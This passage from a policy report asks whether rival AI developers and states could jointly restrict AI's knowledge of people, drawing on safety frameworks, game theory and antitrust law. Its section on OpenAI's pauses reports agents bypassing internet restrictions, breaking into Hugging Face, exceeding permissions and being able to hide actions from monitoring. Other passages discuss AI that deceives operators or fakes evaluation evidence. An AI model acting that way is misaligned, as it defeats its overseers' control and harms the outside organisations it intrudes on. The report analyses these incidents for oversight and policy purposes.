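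Supporters of a pivotal act can reply that a developer who builds dangerous AI also makes a decision for everyone. If the AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the developer has imposed that risk on them without asking. They can argue that the leader would be using force to prevent a greater wrong, and that it could use force only to stop the dangerous projects, leaving governments otherwise in place and giving humanity time to decide what to do next. Pace thought there were probably ethical ways to do this that relied less on force, with the leader gaining influence by providing something of enormous value.

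This reply is persuasive only if the leader is right about the danger. A rival that considers human models harmless would see the act as an ordinary seizure of power. And if leads as short as today's were enough for a pivotal act, several developers would get the chance. Suppose five of them did, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it had to act. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would act wrongly is

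$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$$

Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. A group can reduce it by requiring several members to agree before anyone acts. An elected government or an alliance of governments would also have a better claim than a company to act for others. But each country that joined an alliance would want a say in what it did, so the plan would depend less on one developer's lead and more on coordination, which Shah had named as the other way to make the restriction work.

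## What happened when developers or states restrained themselves alone?

No frontier developer is known to keep human models out of its AI, so there is no direct evidence of how rivals would react if one did. But AI companies have promised to pause dangerous work, paused some of it, and let outsiders inspect it. Governments have restricted manipulative AI, and in 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. These restraints differ from keeping human models out of AI, some of them greatly.

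### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of danger. The commitment didn't depend on what competitors did.

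Anthropic's unilateral commitment lasted 29 months, until version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

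Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. No rival had taken advantage of a pause, and Anthropic changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to follow its safety recommendations for the industry, but only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a *conditional commitment*, a promise to accept a restriction for as long as certain others accept it too. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

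A pause delays a company for a limited time, after which it can go back to selling the same products. Leaving out human models would take away its chat assistant for as long as the restriction lasted. If Anthropic was unwilling to promise a pause without similar promises from rivals, it would probably be even less willing to give up human models while rivals kept them.

The original policy may still have influenced rivals. GovAI reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, that 11 others have since adopted similar ones, and that the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is hard to tell how many of these companies were following Anthropic and how many were responding to governments or public concern. Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it when it requires a pause.

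### What the other companies promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar rule. If an AI reaches a level OpenAI calls Critical, such as being able to improve itself without human researchers, the company says it will halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

But in the 2025 update, OpenAI also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

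Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to use its AI for a serious cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable AI that stops only 60. Attackers can switch to the rival's AI, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent few additional attacks. The clause might let OpenAI relax its safeguards so that they stop, say, 80.

This reasoning is fairly good for dangers from customers. It doesn't work for an AI that deceives its own operators, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's audits more reliable.

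Google DeepMind similarly warned, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore said publicly that their response to some dangers may depend on what their competitors do.

### Limits on manipulation

None of these companies tries to stop its AI from learning about people, but their frameworks treat the ability to influence people differently. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the most serious level of persuasion, which an AI would reach if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

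In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's second version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It also lists five dangers that need more research, but persuasion isn't one of them. The closest two are AI that acts on its own for long periods and may trick people along the way, and AI that uses deception to get around its safeguards.

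OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking the danger. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

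In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The new threshold covers AI that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. This is the closest existing company limit to a restriction on human models, and it shows that rivals don't always follow when one company drops a limit. But Google responds to an AI that crosses the threshold with tests and safeguards, and doesn't try to build one that knows less about people.

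Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take much the same approach, calling for evidence that AI systems lack the *propensity* to deceive or manipulate users. A system with detailed knowledge of how to manipulate people could meet that standard if it reliably refrained from doing so. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that such a system could also make the evidence look better than it was.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm or are likely to. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The ban still allows companies to train a model on the whole web, collect human ratings, and build an AI that predicts people very well.

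The ban doesn't put European developers at a disadvantage at home, because an American company that sells in Europe has to obey it too. A state can limit the disadvantage a restriction causes its own developers by applying it to every product sold in its market, whoever built it. This wouldn't be enough to keep human models out of AI, since a developer could leave them out of its European products and use them everywhere else.

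*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026) describes how two of China's largest technology companies prepared for the country's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Disabling a product removes users' access to it but does not change the underlying model.

The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would even have required some modelling of people. It would have banned emotional manipulation and required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in if someone was in extreme distress. They can hardly do this with an AI that has no model of human feelings, so a regulator that wants to protect lonely or suicidal users can regard a human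 model as a safety feature.

### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August 2026, when the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the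 incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

Rivals kept releasing models around the time of OpenAI's pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. These dates don't show that either company sped up to take advantage of the pause. Companies usually prepare such releases for months, and news of the pause came out only around 25 September, after Anthropic's launch.

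OpenAI also shelved a release, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI could lose customers as well as time, since those who want a better model may buy one elsewhere.

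OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to hold back. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that can't control its AI faces lawsuits and loses customers' trust whatever its rivals do. These pauses therefore support the earlier point that a developer may act alone against a danger mainly to itself.

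They also had a clear end, since OpenAI could resume once it had fixed the flaws it knew about. A developer that kept human models out of its AI would have no such list of flaws to fix, and would have to decide for itself when, if ever, human models had become safe.

Outsiders could check only part of what OpenAI had done. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

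### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Fudenberg and Koh add that other industry leaders soon voiced support for a slower pace, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

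Anthropic began carrying out its promise within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that what it gives them will depend on each assessment's needs and include partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

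The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

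Some outside evaluators have more generous terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by its models to subvert human control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's account of what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

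The smallest assessment comes closest to addressing human models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. The review will examine how the models behave rather than measure what they have learned about people.

Anthropic's example probably had some effect on OpenAI, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. But both promises came after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. California also sued OpenAI shortly before the November announcement, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure, whereas Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He welcomes the programme but thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman pledged.

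Rivals may find this kind of restraint unusually easy to copy. An evaluator takes up some staff time and may find something embarrassing, but doesn't make the AI less useful to customers. Even so, OpenAI's version was weaker than the one it had promised to match. A developer that gave up human models and hoped others would follow would be asking them to sacrifice far more.

### The White House Accord

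On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes what each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use
- a team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
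- a committee of its board to oversee the auditors' reports

The Accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify what an auditor has to test. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the Accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

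CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed, but the Accord provides no other consequence.

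All six companies are American, so the Accord doesn't bind Chinese developers. The dangers it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that gets into computer systems in unintended ways. It doesn't list manipulation, so a company could train on everything people have ever written and build the most persuasive AI in the world without breaking any promise in the Accord.

The Accord's main advantage over Anthropic's old promise to pause is that direct competitors accepted it together, so none of them has to fear that complying will put it behind the others. They could agree partly because the terms demand little. A modest common promise can also give a company an excuse to do less. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

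### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and the military destroyed its stockpile.

At first the Soviet Union appeared to follow. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

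The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme while publicly supporting the ban. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. The United States had stopped, but it could not prove this to its rival's satisfaction. A developer that removed human models from its AI could meet the same disbelief, since rivals might suspect it was secretly keeping a second system.

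American officials thought they were giving up little. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that further American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Not everyone agreed that the weapons were useless. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect people over large areas, and the Soviet Union clearly thought such weapons worth having. But even if the weapons were useful, the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, which made giving them up much less risky.

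The lack of verification was more damaging. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but nobody could demand an inspection, and experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

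The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, so Nixon's decision did not cause it. No one can say whether it would have grown less if the United States had continued its own. The American restraint has lasted, and neither superpower used its biological weapons in a war with the other. The United States could keep to its decision without restraint from its rivals because even a Soviet violation this large didn't leave the country unable to defend itself.

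A developer or state that gives up human models would be in a similar position only if it has a good substitute or little need for them. A government that left them out only of AI for technical work would probably lose little even if a rival cheated. If it left them out of all its advanced AI, nuclear weapons would not help against a rival that secretly kept human models and used them in diplomacy or commerce.

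## What agreement between rivals would the restriction need?

A company that depends on selling chat assistants has no fallback comparable to the American nuclear deterrent. It would probably give up human models only under a common rule or a conditional commitment that its main rivals also accept. Kumar and Garrabrant did not draft such a rule, so negotiators would have to work out the terms.

### What the rule would have to cover

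A ban on human models in all AI would forbid spam filters and predictive text, since both contain a little information about how people write. Negotiators would probably restrict only systems above some threshold.

The simplest threshold is the computing power used in training, but it goes out of date. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could stay just under the limit and still build a system that would originally have needed about eight times the limit. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but inspectors can test a system's capability only after the developer has built it.

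Both kinds of threshold leave another gap. A company could train a huge model only on science, train a small chat model just below the threshold, and connect the two. The large model would plan, and the small one would predict how the engineers will react. So the rule would have to cover combinations of systems as well as single ones.

Negotiators would also have to choose between limits on data, tasks and feedback. Companies would find a ban on human feedback easiest to accept, but training on the web would still give an AI a great deal of information about people. A limit on data would achieve more, but it would need a list of permitted sources, and someone would have to rule on borderline ones, such as a medical textbook with a chapter on anxious patients.

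Some uses of human models are valuable enough that governments would want exceptions, and each exception offers a way round the rule:

- **Medicine.** An AI that helps psychiatrists has to predict what will frighten or reassure a patient. A company could train one on millions of therapy sessions, which are also a detailed record of how to change people's minds.
- **Teaching.** A good tutor works out what a pupil wrongly believes and how to keep her interested. A company could rename its chat assistant a tutor and go on selling it to everyone.
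- **Safety research.** Researchers who study manipulation need an AI that can manipulate, and alignment research requires thinking about people. But a developer could call its most advanced model a research project and keep it inside the company, where it could deceive the engineers who oversee it.

Negotiators could limit the damage by exempting only systems well below the threshold and forbidding developers to connect them to anything above it. Doctors and teachers would then have to make do with weaker AI.

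Rivals would also have to agree on when the rule ends. If it expired on a fixed date, developers could collect data and prepare training runs in advance, and the race would resume as soon as it ended. The rule could instead end when some condition is met. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A similar condition for human models might never be met, because systems without them can't do the alignment research that would produce the consensus, which makes the exception for safety research the hardest one to refuse.

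### Who would have to join

An agreement among three or four leading companies would be the easiest to negotiate. It would keep human models out of the most capable systems, at least for a while. But Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about three to seven months. If the leaders gave up chat assistants, companies slightly behind them would take their customers, and the income might soon help them catch up in other ways.

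A wider agreement would have to include these followers, among them Chinese developers. Chinese state media have already objected to China being left out of a similar plan. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, *China Daily* replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

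Even an agreement that every developer signed could not recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Those models contain a lot of information about people, and anyone can train them further. The agreement could prevent new releases, so that the freely available models fell further behind. It would also have to forbid developers of scientific AI from publishing their models' weights, or someone could train those models on human text.

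### When a promise holds

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider two states that may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They compare the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind with those they themselves consider more accurate. The table applies both sets of payoffs to two developers deciding whether to hold back from using human models, to help show whether they would keep an agreement to do so. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

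| What the two developers do | First developer's payoff if supporters of racing are right | First developer's payoff if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Only the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Neither holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first developer holds back | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs creates a *prisoner's dilemma*. The developer does better by using human models whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

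With the second set, a developer that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, and one that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Both outcomes are stable, so everything depends on trust. If $p$ is the chance that the rival complies, holding back pays when

$$5p > 3p + 1(1 - p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

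Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first set of payoffs to the second in three steps. They lower the payoff from mutual racing because of the danger, lower the payoff from racing alone because a lead may not bring domination, and raise the payoff from mutual restraint because cooperation brings benefits of its own. The first two steps aren't enough, because a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument therefore depends on how much the two sides gain by cooperating. That gain is doubtful for human models, since both developers would lose their income from chat assistants.

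A conditional commitment can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating ends the rival's restraint. Suppose the payoffs in the first column arrive every month for $n$ months, and a cheat enjoys $k$ months before the rival starts using human models too. Cheating pays when

$$4k + 2(n - k) > 3n, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > \frac{n}{2}$$

In an 18-month race, a developer gains by cheating if its rival takes more than nine months to respond. The rival first has to discover the cheating, which may be very difficult, and then train a new model on human data. If discovery takes four months and training takes six, the response comes too late for the threat of it to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh found that the problem is worse if developers keep new models private for a while.

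Rivals are rarely equal, which makes agreement harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligent AI, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. It finds four possible situations. Both states pause without an agreement if they consider a catastrophe terrible enough, and both race if they care more about losing the lead. In between, there is one situation where each will pause if it trusts the other, and another where the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

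In that last case, a promise of equal restraint won't satisfy the state that is behind. The leading state might also have to offer something like a share in its scientific discoveries. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a stable pause currently seems limited, though they argue that it is growing as people take the danger more seriously.

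### Rewards and penalties

A rule could also change the payoffs by rewarding developers that comply or penalising those that don't. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to examine when this is worthwhile. Developers race for a large prize, and each is careful or careless. A careless developer works $s$ times as fast but loses everything with probability $p$. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has been more successful.

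Two careless developers win the prize $s$ times as fast as two careful ones but keep it with probability $1 - p$. As a group, developers therefore do better by being careful when $s(1-p) < 1$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But a careless developer also takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carefulness spreads only when the danger is greater still:

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%.

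| Chance that a careless developer loses everything | What developers do without a rule | What would be best for them as a group | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Careless | Careful | Helps |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Not needed |

With more than two developers, the middle region grows and the last region disappears, because it becomes more likely that a careless developer wins. If the prize is far off and developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, most of them choose to be careful even without a rule, and adding one can make them too cautious.

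For a rule on human models, $s$ would be the speed that human models add. If they doubled a developer's speed, the rule would benefit developers as a group only if human models carried more than a 50% chance of ruin. That threshold is very high because Han and colleagues count only what the developers win and lose, which is a weakness of their model. If a failure could also kill people who have no share in the prize, a much smaller risk would justify the rule.

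Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that careless behaviour is less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small, well-connected minority. This partly supports starting with the leading companies, but it depends on others copying them when they succeed. A company that gives up its main product may not look successful enough to copy.

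*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds penalties and rewards to the model. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but loses some speed itself. Even if punishment slows both sides equally, careful behaviour wins throughout the middle region when the penalty brings the careless developer to a complete halt. But where the risk is low, penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress fast work that would have benefited everyone.

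Rewards don't cause that problem. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a careful developer gives up 1.5 units of its own speed to add 3 to another careful developer's. With $s = 1.5$, this lowers, from 78% to 44%, the risk at which careful developers who give rewards can beat careless ones. But developers who accept rewards without giving any do better still, so few go on giving them. In the middle region, penalties usually reduce carelessness more than rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore recommend penalties when a technology is known to be very dangerous and rewards when its danger is unknown. The danger of human models is unknown, so by this reasoning a government might start by giving restrained developers research grants or cheap computing power.

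They also found that copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, since a careless developer gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. Fernández Domingos and Han got a somewhat different result when they modelled their own experiment. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. At 60% it was to start unsafely and then copy, and at 10% to be unsafe always. These results assume that players reliably imitate success, and a much noisier version of the model fitted the volunteers' choices better. Still, developers that intend to copy one another would be wise to agree on a common starting date.

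A third kind of incentive punishes only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who may promise to be safe, where the promise takes effect only if everyone involved makes it. The other developer or an outside body punishes anyone who promises and then cheats, but not those who openly refuse to promise. Compared with punishing all unsafe developers, this improves safety in the middle region and leaves useful fast work alone where the risk is low.

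An agreement on human models could work in the same way. It would take effect only once every developer on a list had signed, and any that broke it would be fined. No developer would have to give up human models while a listed rival kept them, but a single refusal would prevent the agreement from taking effect. In the 2021 model, most of the developers who are willing to commit act unsafely when the other side won't commit.

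### Could states agree?

Many American politicians and executives believe that a race with China is unavoidable and that the United States must win it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that shortly after the call for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

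Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in the winner's own interest. Fast development leaves less time to make AI safe at each stage, and a rival that expects to be dominated may start a war to prevent it. Winning also might not bring domination, because a country may need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gets that far.

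They also argue that a state can make its rivals less likely to race by holding back, because racing would persuade them that they have to do the same. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate during the Cold War, and suggest using inspections and severe economic sanctions to enforce an agreement.

But they don't estimate how likely such cooperation is, and they admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. They also take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its opponent will race. In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in it. That view may be harder to maintain after September 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, Amodei called for a slowdown but also wanted to widen the American lead over China.

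The case that a race is avoidable is therefore stronger than the case that states will agree to avoid it. To agree, each state would have to believe that the other wouldn't exploit a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use very powerful AI to trample its adversaries. It concludes that such a promise would be hard to make credible to an adversary already convinced that US intentions are bad, but could be quite valuable if the adversary is unsure.

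### Compared with a limit on speed or computing power

A limit on computing power slows all advanced AI, including AI that designs drugs or weapons. A shared rule against human models would let that work continue at full speed. Governments might find such a rule easier to accept than a computing limit, because they could keep their AI for technical work. Companies would probably find it harder. OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT under a computing limit, but a rule against human models would take away the product that most of its customers pay for.

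The rule would also leave the race itself in place, because each developer would still gain by being the first to build a powerful scientific AI. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives some idea of the difference. Suppose that leaving out human models removes 80% of every lab's hazard (an invented figure) and the three labs keep racing at the same speed. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to

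$$1 - e^{-0.2 \times 1.386} \approx 24\%$$

where 1.386 is the three labs' total hazard at full speed. That is a large improvement, but a common limit on research spending lowers the risk much further, to well under 10%. The labs would also probably race harder once their AI seemed safer.

Gan finds that labs in the model would slow down on their own if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. An agreement on human models could require this, but the discoveries would also reach rivals that hadn't signed.

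### Competition law

Companies that make an agreement among themselves, without a government, may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts competitors' agreements to reduce output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

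Four subscribers to AI services have already brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. An agreement to give up human models would be easier to challenge in court, because it would remove the chat assistant.

The companies could argue that they were protecting the public. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Others think the companies should agree on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, American regulators have allowed companies to share technical information about cyber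 threats since 2014, but this doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on the capabilities or release dates of their AI.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

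A law requiring every developer to leave out human models would avoid most of these problems, since the companies would not need to make a deal with one another. Smaller developers could also try to influence it before it passed. But Congress would have to forbid some of the most popular software in the country, and President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

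## Could anyone check that a rival's AI has no human models?

A law or treaty against human models would need some way to catch developers who break it. Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power by looking for hardware. Training a leading AI takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and those chips fill large buildings, use a lot of power and give off heat. But to enforce a rule against human models, inspectors would have to find out what an AI has learned.

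An inspector standing outside two companies' buildings could not tell which company was training a model on proofs and physics papers and which was using novels and private messages. If both models have 7 billion parameters and are trained on the same number of tokens with the same chips, the companies use the same amount of electricity and each end up with a file of about 14 gigabytes.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable way to detect what harm an AI might do before it does it.

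### How much knowledge of people is too much?

Inspectors would need a definition of a violation, and every system would fail one that ruled out any information about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term *implicit human models* for the traces of people that reach even a system trained on abstract puzzles. It also mentions work by Shah and others on learning people's preferences from the state of the world. For example, an AI that sees an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that people have been walking around it.

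A commenter on the 2019 post thought the problem was much more fundamental, because almost every practical concept contains information about humans. For example, a robot that crosses a room moves a huge number of air molecules and perhaps knocks over a vase. A rule that limits the robot's side effects has to count the vase and ignore the air, and that choice already depends on human values. The commenter suggested that quantum field theory, the physics of fundamental particles and forces, might be the only knowledge free of information about humans, but wasn't sure even about that.

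Another commenter replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of humans for its own sake, so a definition that permits only fundamental physics is the wrong one. The first commenter still thought that developers would have to accept a less practical system to avoid more of the hazards.

Given this reply, inspectors could ignore the concept of a vase and test for abilities that make an AI dangerous, such as predicting which of two false explanations an engineer would believe. But abilities come in degrees. When Shah and Garrabrant discussed human models in 2021, Shah insisted on treating human modelling as a scale, say from 0 to 10. Nobody has built such a scale, and even with one, rivals might agree that a 1 is harmless and a 9 is a violation but argue for years about a 4.

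### Checking the training data

The simplest check on data is attestation, in which the developer signs a statement of what data it used. This takes almost no effort and makes lying easier to punish, but it proves only that the developer made the claim.

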